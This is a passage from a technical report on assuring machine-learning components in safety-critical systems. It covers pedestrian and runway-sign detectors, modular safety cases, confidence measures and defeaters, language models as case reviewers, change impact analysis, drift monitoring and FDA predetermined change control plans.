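The result for one figure, a male construction worker, was worse than the average. He accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and each figure appears in about a third of the pedestrian images at that distance. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in almost 9% of his images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker. The OOD detector is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, and it probably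 rejected the worker because he looked different from the three figures in the training data.

SMIRK also performed worse on "occluded" pedestrians, meaning those entering or leaving the camera's view. Recall was 84% for the model alone and 78% with the OOD detector. The simulated road has no hedges or parked cars, so the test did not cover pedestrians hidden behind them.

### Whether SMIRK's limits were strict enough

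The limits were too loose to support a strong safety claim. Borg and colleagues adapted them from earlier research instead of deriving them from an acceptable collision rate. With a limit of 7%, the out-of-distribution detector could cause thousands of additional misses without failing the test.

The requirement for sequences is also inconsistent with the limit used in the results. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the component must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The results use a limit of 3%, and the measured failure rate of 2.3% passes only under that limit.

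The false-positive rate of 0.21% is calculated over all images, and nearly all of them contain a pedestrian. About half of the model's 330 false positives were pyramids, which amounts to roughly 3% of the images without a pedestrian. That 3% is probably a better guide to ghost braking than 0.21%. The other false positives were mostly distant children whose boxes matched the labels poorly, and braking for them would have been correct.

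### Testing the integrated system

Integration tests check the component together with the radar, the rules and the brakes. Borg and colleagues varied six things, including the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, which gave 2,430 combinations. From these they selected 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of values. SMIRK gave the brake command at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

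In one of the two collisions, a woman started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h). The car hit her at 15.99 m/s. In the other, a woman started 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h), and the car braked to 3.11 m/s (11 km/h) before hitting her.

The learned component was apparently not to blame for either collision, because it recognised the pedestrian as soon as the radar gave a warning. But the car lost almost no speed before the first collision. The car and the woman would have taken about a second to meet, and firm braking at 8 m/s² would have slowed the car by 4 m/s in half that time. A late radar warning or a delay in the brakes could explain why it slowed so little. A test of the model on stored images would not have revealed either problem.

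SMIRK also passed 13 scenarios with simple shapes, for which it should not brake, and repeats of all 38 scenarios with small random changes. These tests are useful for finding faults but provide little statistical evidence. If the 25 pedestrian scenarios were a random sample, 25 correct brake commands would show, with 95% confidence, only that SMIRK fails to brake for at most 11% of pedestrians. Only four scenarios featured the construction worker, too few to expose a miss rate of 9%.

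The simulator's scenery barely changes, and the only objects SMIRK had to distinguish from people were simple shapes, so the tests provide little evidence of how it would handle dogs, road signs or rubbish bags. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues also report from earlier work that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. The safety case covers only the learned component and assumes that the rest of the car complies with ISO 26262.

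The SMIRK safety case also relies on the driver, who has to brake when SMIRK rejects an image. This is reasonable for a driver aid, since the driver would have to brake anyway in a car without SMIRK. But the safety case includes no trials with drivers, who might pay less attention if they trusted the system. A driverless car would need a different response to a rejected image, such as slowing down.

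### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) use redundancy to reach a higher assurance level in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their system finds airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera. It could warn the pilots, or brake automatically, if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. They assign this function level C.

Two neural networks process each image, and a conventional safety monitor compares their outputs. If the networks identify different signs, or their boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that, under established aviation practice, each network then needs to meet only level D, while the system as a whole meets level C.

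This argument depends on the networks being different enough not to make the same mistakes. One is a YOLO network written in MATLAB, and the other is a larger network of another type, written in Python. Different people developed them, using images from different flight simulators. The requirements also include different hardware and separate testers.

Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks instead of the final executable code. They justified the other five, including traceability and structural coverage, through the architecture. For these five, the claim that the two networks seldom make the same error replaces the missing evidence about each network.

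That claim needs stronger support. The monitor can detect only disagreement between the networks, so it gives no warning if both miss a sign. Both datasets also follow the same requirements, which cover three airports, four types of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres. Any omission from these requirements could affect both networks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* identifies omissions in a shared specification as an important source of common faults.

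The monitor's threshold is also lenient. Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum overlap (IoU) at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to achieve a particular error rate. Two equal-sized boxes can meet this threshold even if one is shifted sideways by half a sign's width.

The most useful additional evidence would be a count of how often both networks are wrong about the same sign. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) includes a hazard analysis that allows a different level C component, a runway detector, one failure per 10,000 approaches. If the sign classifier had to meet a similar limit per sign, demonstrating it directly would take about 30,000 independent signs without a joint error, and the classifier's published data record lists 552 images.

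## How does evidence about the model enter the system's case, and how is it judged?

SMIRK's safety case covers only the learned component and assumes that the rest of the car is sound. For a car on public roads, engineers would have to fit such a case into a larger one for the whole vehicle. The detector's developers and the vehicle's engineers would have to exchange information, because the developers may not know how the car uses the detector's output, and the engineers may not know where the detector fails.

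### What the two teams exchange

The vehicle's engineers give the detector's developers the safety requirements, a description of the operational design domain, and details of the camera, the car's speed and how the decision component uses each detection. The developers return their test results, the assumptions behind those results and the detector's known insufficiencies.

Hawkins explains that developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must report unmet or partly met requirements and list known insufficiencies, with the region of the input space where each one occurs.

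A useful entry would state that the detector loses 1% of signs in clear weather and 10% when visibility is below 200 metres, and would give the number of foggy approaches in the test. An entry that only reads "worse in fog" is of little use, because the vehicle's engineers need the separate rates to account for a back-up that may fail in the same fog. In the earlier example of two channels, multiplying the average rates gave a joint loss of 1 sign in 8,300, but the true figure was 1 in 200.

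The vehicle's engineers then decide how to respond. Hawkins mentions adding requirements, changing the design, gathering more data, or renegotiating the requirement so that the system has to work only up to a certain level of fog. Reports to the system level can also reveal new hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and the team revisited the hazard analysis after discovering it.

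### Modules and their assumptions

Engineers call a case made of separately written parts a modular case. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) includes a chapter on structuring such cases and integrating the parts. Each module offers a guarantee *G* that depends on assumptions:

if *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ are true, then *G* is true.

The detector's developers supply evidence for this whole statement. The vehicle's case can rely on *G* only if it also contains evidence for every assumption. *G* might be that the detector loses at most 0.9% of stop signs, the limit from the earlier fault tree.

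| Assumption behind the guarantee | Support in the vehicle's case |
|---|---|
| The camera delivers 10 frames a second | Timing tests of the camera and its data link |
| The car drives itself at no more than 54 km/h | Tests of the speed limit in the driving software |
| Visibility is at least 350 metres | Tests of the fog sensor and the car's response |
| The lens is clean | None |

The missing support in the last row is easy to overlook. If the team that recorded the test images wiped the lens every morning, it may never have considered that the test depended on a clean lens. The vehicle's engineers may believe that pre-processing handles dirty lenses because, as Hawkins notes, it can reject images with dead pixels or detectable camera damage. But a thin film of road salt doesn't damage pixels, so pre-processing may accept the image.

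Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of signs through a clean lens and 20% through a dirty one, and the lens is dirty on 3% of approaches. It then misses about 1.1% of signs overall, which is above the limit. Each module could still pass its own review, because the test report is accurate and the fault tree's arithmetic is correct.

The detector's developers could fix this by testing with dirty lenses and dropping the assumption, or the vehicle's engineers could add a sensor that prevents automated driving when the lens is dirty. If the sensor caught 90% of dirty lenses in time, the detector would miss about 0.6% of signs while the car drives itself.

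AMLAS provides a deployment assumptions log for such conditions, but the log is useful only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. The two teams should review it together and find the claim in the vehicle's case that supports each entry.

### From the system claim to the test report

AMLAS turns its records into an argument with the help of patterns. A pattern is a diagram of claims with blanks in it, such as "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". Developers fill in the blanks and attach the records from the corresponding stage. For the stop-sign detector, one path through the patterns looks like this, with each claim resting partly on the one below it:

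| Claim | AMLAS label | Other support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The car fails to stop at no more than 1 stop sign in 10,000 | None (vehicle's case) | Fault tree; evidence about the brakes and the map |
| The detector meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | G1.1 | Integration tests; plans for monitoring |
| Development of the model satisfied those requirements | G2.1 | Evidence that the ML safety requirements capture them (G2.3) |
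| The model meets its ML safety requirements | G2.2 | Robustness results; arguments about data and training |
| Its mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90 | G5.1 | Evidence that verification was independent (G5.2) |
| It reaches 0.90 on the verification data | G5.3 | Evidence that the data and test computer are suitable (G5.9, G5.6) |
| The test results show this | G5.5 | The test report itself |

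G2.3 is the weakest step in this example. An earlier counterexample showed that a detector can score 0.90 and still miss the sign in 10% of frames, twice what the safety requirement allows. Even a perfect test report would therefore not support the claim about the car.

The pattern doesn't prevent this mistake, because a team can put a weak document in the place meant for evidence that the requirements are valid. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. The pattern mainly helps an assessor by showing where each piece of evidence should be, which makes gaps easier to find.

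### Evidence about the evidence

A test report is evidence that the detector has a certain property. The case also needs separate evidence about the test itself, to show that the labels were right and that the developers never saw the test images.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues separate the two kinds of evidence in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They mark six points in the argument that need a separate "confidence argument": the operating environment, the ML safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. For a component that reads hospital scans, a confidence argument might cite the fact that the training data include all four models of MRI scanner used in UK hospitals.

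| Evidence about the detector | Reason to doubt it | Evidence that addresses the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on verification images | Some labels may be wrong | Audit by a second labelling team |
| Miss rate on verification images | Developers may have tuned the model on them | Access log; dates of recording |
| Result of the haze test | Artificial haze may be easier than real fog | Comparison on photographs taken in measured fog |
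| Proof of local robustness | The verifier may contain an error | Check by a separate program |

The distinction also helps an assessor avoid counting evidence twice. A complete access log makes a good test result more credible, but it is not evidence that the detector finds stop signs, since a poor detector can also be extensively audited.

### When a supplier builds the detector

A car maker may buy its detector from a supplier that has commercial reasons to keep some records secret. The car maker can make up for some missing records better than others.

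| What the supplier may withhold | Problem for the manufacturer | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | They may overlap with the test images | Test on images recorded after the supplier froze the model |
| Development log | Nobody else knows how the supplier chose the model | An assessor reads the log at the supplier's premises |
| Weights | The manufacturer can't run its own proofs | An assessor watches the supplier run them |
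| Unfavourable test results | Known insufficiencies stay hidden | A contractual duty to report them; the manufacturer's own tests |

The last substitute is the weakest, because the manufacturer can find only the failures it thinks to test for. The contract should therefore give an assessor access to all test results, including those for rejected models.

The contract also needs to fix the model's version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on language models that another company can update without notice. The manufacturer then can't assume that the model in use is the one in the safety case.

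Assessors can be independent to different degrees. In DO-178C, an objective "with independence" means that someone other than the author must do the check. Rushby (2017) counts 33 such objectives out of 71 at level A, but only 8 out of 62 at level C. Picardi and colleagues prefer a separate assurance team, but such a team may still work for a company that wants to sell the product. An outside assessor is more independent, but not fully so if the manufacturer pays the fee and chooses who gets the next contract. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check cases and store the approved versions in a registry.

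More distant assessors also usually know less about the system. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that an air-traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may check its presentation instead of its content. An assessor therefore needs enough time, and access to the engineers as well as the files.

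### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector loses 5 of 100 signs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that every test used a clean lens. The detector may still be good enough with a dirty lens, but those tests don't show that it is.

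In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, searching for defeaters is a central part of the work. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), proposes that developers write counterclaims and even whole "countercases" against their own system. The finished case records these challenges and the answers to them.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the assessment in three layers. Assessors first check that the reasoning is logically valid and the evidence suitable. They then look for defeaters, and the developers must answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The assessors may estimate their confidence as a probability only after completing both steps. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, which no credible new information would overturn.

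Each step of the argument can also have a "side claim", which states the conditions under which the reasoning works. For example, the step from the test result to performance on the road would have the side claim "The test images represent the lens as it will be in use". Writing this down would probably have exposed the missing lens check.

Assessors also ask how well a piece of evidence *E* distinguishes a true claim *C* from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby use is

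log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

For instance, a detector that misses 0.1% of signs has a 72% chance of finding all 330 signs in a test, while one that misses 2% has about a 0.13% chance. A perfect result is more than 500 times as likely from the better detector, so it is strong evidence that the detector is the better one. If 99% of good detectors and 95% of bad ones come with a complete development log, a good detector is only 1.04 times as likely to have one, so the log by itself is almost no evidence that the detector is good.

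The method has no reliable test of whether the search for defeaters is complete. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* identifies the lack of a standard way to cover all the relevant arguments as a weakness, and suggests examining each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. These headings might prompt someone to ask about a dirty lens, but they can't guarantee that anyone will.

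### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor who has examined every claim still has to decide whether the whole case is strong enough. Researchers have proposed calculating this from the assessor's confidence in each part. If a claim needs all of its *n* subclaims to be true and they are independent, the simplest calculation multiplies the confidence in each:

confidence = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

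If they may be related, a more cautious formula adds up the doubts:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ)], or 0 if this is negative

With 20 subclaims at 95% each, the first formula gives 36% and the second gives 0%. A more detailed case can therefore score worse than a vague one because it has more parts. Bloomfield and Rushby used both formulas in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use.

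The new method combines confidence in subclaims differently depending on why a claim has several of them. If two subclaims cover different kinds of road, both must be true for the claim to hold. If they are separate lines of evidence for the same claim, the second should increase confidence. If each line leaves 10% doubt and the doubts are independent, the two together leave 1% doubt, or 99% confidence. Multiplying the two confidences would instead give 81%.

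In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 earlier proposals. Most included a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but only two included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then looked for similar cases in which the method gave an implausible answer, and found them for nine of the 12 proposals.

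This can happen when an assessor averages confidence across subclaims. Suppose a case has ten essential subclaims, and the assessor is certain of nine but knows that the tenth, "the lens is clean", is false. An equally weighted average still gives 90% confidence in the conclusion, even though it depends on the false subclaim.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the published counterexamples do not affect their new method, partly because it calculates confidence only for arguments that have already passed the logical check. Their reply answers the counterexamples well but does not meet the request for controlled experiments or historical studies, and nobody yet knows how often cases rated at 95% confidence turn out to be right.

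The numbers may still be useful for comparison. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that the Assurance 2.0 researchers themselves gave little weight to the absolute values for higher-level claims. An assessor could instead vary the confidence in one subclaim at a time to see where more evidence would help most. In practice, engineers mostly judge cases by peer review, defeaters and checklists, and many distrust numerical methods.

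### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod case

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the more basic objection that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She argued that analysts should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, as in a hazard analysis.

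The 2009 Nimrod inquiry describes a safety case that failed in this way. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not check the work properly.

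This is strong evidence that a safety case and an independent adviser can both fail to stop a dangerous system, but weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because other approaches can also become paperwork. Graydon and Holloway write that Britain adopted safety cases partly because a committee in the 1970s found that prescriptive rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

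Assurance 2.0 is a more direct reply to Leveson because it requires developers to look for reasons they might be wrong, called defeaters. But developers who want approval can choose defeaters that are easy to answer. The search is more credible if a separate team does it and the company rewards that team for finding serious problems. For the stop-sign detector, this team could start from the claim "the car will miss this sign" and try to find signs, weather and lens conditions that make it true.

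### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have tested whether language models can help review safety cases, since a model can read a long case quickly and has no stake in the product's approval. Yu and colleagues gave four models the text of four published cases, including one for a painkiller pump and one for the part of Baidu's driving software that predicts how other road users will move. The models reviewed each case on four criteria: whether its links are clear, its structure is correct, its wording is sufficient, and its argument withstands criticism. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, the study produced 960 reviews.

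One researcher scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included detailed steps and an example review, but its average for usefulness alone was worse, at about 2.7. Without the steps or the example, the models' averages ranged from 2.9 to 3.6.

Some of the reviews found real faults. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the pump's case gave no support for the claim that the pump prevents overdoses, and GPT-4.1 found every duplicated label in the same case. But Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that a claim about underdoses also lacked support, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models missed some unsupported claims.

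The models also rated the quality of the cases. Their agreement was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. A single model's overall rating was therefore a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a case.

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the results probably understate what a model can do now. The models also received the argument without the documents behind it, so they could not check whether a test report supported its claim, and a better model alone would not remove that limitation. They sometimes flagged a document as a problem merely because they did not have it.

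Scoring is also difficult because human experts disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) notes that two safety experts in an earlier study agreed little on the quality of defeaters written by a language model. It proposes scoring such defeaters automatically, and evaluates this on cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and CERN's Large Hadron Collider. However, a scoring program trained on experts' ratings can also learn their inconsistencies.

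A more informative test would be to put known faults into complete cases, with all their supporting documents, and count how many each reviewer finds. One fault could be a test report that is valid only for a clean lens, in a case where no other claim covers the lens. This would also show how many faults human reviewers miss, and whether a person and a model together find more than either does alone.

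## Which evidence must be collected again after a change?

A safety case describes one version of a system in one environment, and both can change. The developers may retrain the stop-sign detector, the supplier may discontinue the camera, or the manufacturer may want to sell the car in another country. The roads can also change while the car stays the same. Change impact analysis identifies which evidence a change makes invalid.

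| Evidence | Retraining on new data | New camera or processor | Wider operational design domain | Drift with a fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Usually still valid | Recheck distances and timing | Repeat the hazard analysis for the new conditions | Recheck assumptions about traffic and surroundings |
| Data | Audit the new data; look for overlap with the test images | Recheck that the images resemble the new camera's | Collect data for the new conditions | Compare with recent inputs |
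| Development process | Write a new log | Still valid unless the team retrains | Still valid unless the team retrains | Still valid |
| Model behaviour | Repeat all tests and proofs | Test on the new camera's images, or compare outputs on the new processor | Test the new conditions | Recalculate error rates; test any new kinds of input |
| Integration | Repeat, including tests of monitors | Repeat | Test new scenarios | Recheck back-ups such as the map |
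| Operation | Justify any use of the old field record | Justify any use of the old field record | Old record covers only the old domain | Old record may be out of date |

Retraining invalidates the most evidence about the model, and some of the effects are easy to overlook. If a second channel backs up the detector, the team has to count the two channels' joint failures again, even though the second channel hasn't changed, because the retrained detector may miss different signs. An out-of-distribution detector trained on the old model's training images may also reject images that the retrained model handles well.

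If the team widens the domain without changing the model, the old test results remain valid for the old conditions, and only the new conditions need new results. But the team will often retrain the model to cope with the new conditions, and then it needs new results for the old ones too.

### Why a small retraining can change any output

In ordinary software, engineers can often limit how much work they repeat by reasoning about the code. Suppose they raise the threshold of an altitude-deviation warning from 200 to 250 feet. The output can change only for deviations between those values, so test results at 150 and 300 feet should remain valid. Trace links show which requirement and tests to revise. Side effects are possible, such as through shared memory, but engineers know where to look for them.

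A learned model has no such boundaries, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. Consider a toy detector that gives each object a score:

score = *w*₁ × redness + *w*₂ × octagonal shape

Suppose a stop sign detector calculates a score by multiplying an image's redness and shape value by one weight each and adding the results. It reports a stop sign if the score is at least 1, and both weights start at 1. A faded sign with a redness of 0.3 and a shape value of 0.6 scores 0.9, so the detector misses it. Training on this image raises the weights, say to 1.15 for redness and 1.3 for shape. The faded sign now scores 1.125, and the detector finds it. But the score of a grey octagonal clock, with a redness of 0 and a shape value of 0.8, rises from 0.8 to 1.04, so the detector now reports the clock as a stop sign.

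In a real network, the change in the score for an image *x* after a small retraining is approximately

Δ*s*(*x*) ≈ Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) Δ*wᵢ*

where Δ*wᵢ* is the change in weight *i*, and *gᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly that weight affects the score for this image. Most images depend on many of the same weights, so nearly every score shifts a little. The output changes wherever a score crosses the threshold, and engineers have no practical way to list those images in advance. Retraining only the last layer does not solve this, because every output passes through it.

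A regression is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A better average can hide many regressions. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 signs and the new one misses 80. The new one may miss 80 of the same signs, or it may find all 100 and miss 80 others, perhaps all at roadworks. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same images and examine every newly missed sign.

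### Change impact analysis before machine learning

Most safety standards require change impact analysis but give only general guidance on how to do it. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) describes how engineers did it for conventional systems. The survey ran from November 2013 to January 2014 and received 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 fields, of which aerospace was the most common. Most respondents were engineers, and most had at least five years or five projects of experience. They were recruited through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so they were not a random sample.

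The work was most common while a system was still in development. About half of the respondents had analysed such changes in most or all of their projects, compared with 23% for changes during maintenance. Much of it was "fully manual", which meant reading documents and asking colleagues:

| What changed | Fully manual | Tools at least suggested what the change affected |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 32% | 52% |
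| Requirements | 40% | 26% |
| Safety case | 56% | 16% |
| Results of manual checks | 56% | 21% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 11% |

Respondents named 98 different tools, including Word and Excel, but half of the respondents reported insufficient tool support in most or all projects. Other frequent problems were difficulty estimating the effort a change would take (47%), the huge number of documents and other items to trace (41%), and trace links too coarse to show a change's consequences (38%). Experienced respondents reported these problems almost as often as newcomers did.

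The low figure for assumptions is worrying. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because it reused software that relied on assumptions about the flight path of Ariane 4. The clean lens in the stop-sign example is the same kind of assumption, and searching the code would not reveal it.

Another 29% of respondents said that changes had affected the safety case in few or none of their projects. This is surprising because a safety case refers to so much other evidence. Some teams may have written the case after the changes, but de la Vara and colleagues suspect that many were not keeping it up to date.

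These answers are more than a decade old, and tools have probably improved since. But the survey covered systems in which engineers could at least trace a requirement to the code. With a learned model, engineers can use better tracing to find which tests used the old version, but not to determine which results would still hold for the new one.

### Drift and monitoring in service

Evidence can also become outdated when nobody has changed the car. Sometimes the mix of inputs changes. If foggy encounters rose from 2% to 4%, the overall miss rate of the earlier detector, whose misses were mostly in fog, would nearly double, from 1.1 to 2.1 in 100,000. Sometimes the right answer changes, for instance when a country introduces a new sign. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, warns that a model can deteriorate in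 this way while processor and memory use look normal.

Monitoring in service can show whether the case's assumptions still hold, but crash counts, the most obvious measure, are very slow to reflect a change. Suppose 1,000 cars each pass 20 stop signs a day, the detector misses 1 sign in 100,000, and 1 miss in 100 leads to a crash. The table shows how long it would take to detect a doubling of each rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the change.

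| Measure | Normal rate across the fleet | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes after a missed sign | 1 in 500 days | About 22 years |
| Missed signs | 1 in 5 days | About 12 weeks |
| Missed frames, at 5% of 20 frames per sign | 20,000 a day | Less than a day |

Missed frames are a leading indicator, a measure that can worsen before anyone gets hurt. The car can count many of them because, once it has found a sign, it can check the earlier frames for it. This count leaves out signs that the detector never finds, so the manufacturer also needs to compare the detector's results with a map. The manufacturer also needs evidence that the share of missed frames rises with the danger, because when missed frames cluster together, the detector can miss more signs entirely without that share rising.

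The team should decide in advance what will trigger a review. Without a fixed threshold, a team under commercial pressure can find a harmless explanation for every increase in errors. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a medical review, recommends that a monitoring plan state what to measure and how often, who is responsible, and which thresholds lead to investigation, recalibration, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal. For the detector, the plan might require an investigation if missed frames exceed 6% for a week in any type of weather.

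Incident reports help discover hazards that nobody listed, such as a vehicle braking for a picture of a stop sign on a lorry, but they are poor at revealing slow decline. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events can't capture gradual deterioration because gradual deterioration is not a reportable event.

A developer can also link these measurements to the safety case and update the case continuously. If missed frames exceed the limit, software can mark the claim about missed signs as unsupported and alert the team. Nirujan and colleagues describe similar software for releases, which blocks a new model that fails a safety threshold or lacks verifiable records of its origin. Many of the studies they reviewed offer only designs or prototypes, and fewer report tests in realistic production settings. Automated rules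 work well for finding missing or expired evidence, but a rule that checks only a test score would still accept a new test in which every lens was clean.

### Predetermined change control plans

Retraining is a common response to drift, but a significant change to an approved medical device usually requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the procedure:

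1. The manufacturer lists the planned changes, with a reason for each. It states whether software or people will install them, and whether they will apply to every device or only at certain hospitals. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. For each change, the manufacturer writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from development.
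3. The manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.
5. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original and with the latest version. If the new version fails for a reason it can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.
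6. After a release, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users as necessary and monitors the device.

The comparison with the original is important because small losses can add up. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, the total loss could reach ten points after five updates.

The planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

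| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a named group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
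| Feeding-tube checker | Higher sensitivity; more types of X-ray machine | Detection of a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example is the strictest, because the change itself was in the plan and only the method of checking it was different.

The current version of this guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts: the planned changes, the method, and the assessment of their impact. It is guidance, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

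Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one, citing *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies may have counted devices or plans differently.

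### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares its authorised first version with a second version developed under a plan. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer. The new version adds a second network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

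On the same 300 patients, the new version identified 44.6% of those with the disease, up from 41.0% for the old version, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The plan required evidence that neither figure had dropped by more than ten percentage points, and the new version passed. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published rates imply that eight of these were corrections and two were regressions. Two regressions in 300 cases are compatible with a true regression rate of up to 2.1%, by the formula for test size.

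This is reasonable evidence that the update did no great harm, but the test has two weaknesses. The developers had already used these 300 patients to validate the first version, so they knew how that version performed on them. The cases also date from 2005 to 2018, so they cannot show whether patients or scanners have changed since. In its guidance, the FDA addresses both problems by asking manufacturers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data and keep their data relevant.

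### Updates to aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities treat a retrained model as a change to an approved design. In Europe, an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, but major changes normally need EASA's approval. Because EASA's Issue 02 guidance and the draft ED-324 exclude learning in service, any retraining must happen between approved versions. Medical device manufacturers also generally lock their models after authorisation.

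UN Regulation No. 156 requires car manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. The manufacturer assesses whether each update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers and, if it does, goes back to the approval authority. The authority therefore checks how the company decides which updates to bring back, whereas the FDA approves particular changes and the tests for them. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sending out an update.

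### Whether to approve changes in advance

The main argument for advance approval is that leaving a model unchanged can also be dangerous. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the burden of reassessment often leads manufacturers in Europe to sell devices with static models, whose accuracy can decline as patients and clinical practice change. The reform would add PCCPs to European device law. Advance approval also fixes the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, which makes it harder to justify a disappointing update afterwards.

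IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical regulators, lists several disadvantages of these plans. The first submission takes longer to prepare and review, revising the plan will usually require new approval, and some countries do not accept such plans. The forum suggests that a manufacturer could avoid delaying its launch by adding the plan when it first submits a change. The European Union's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

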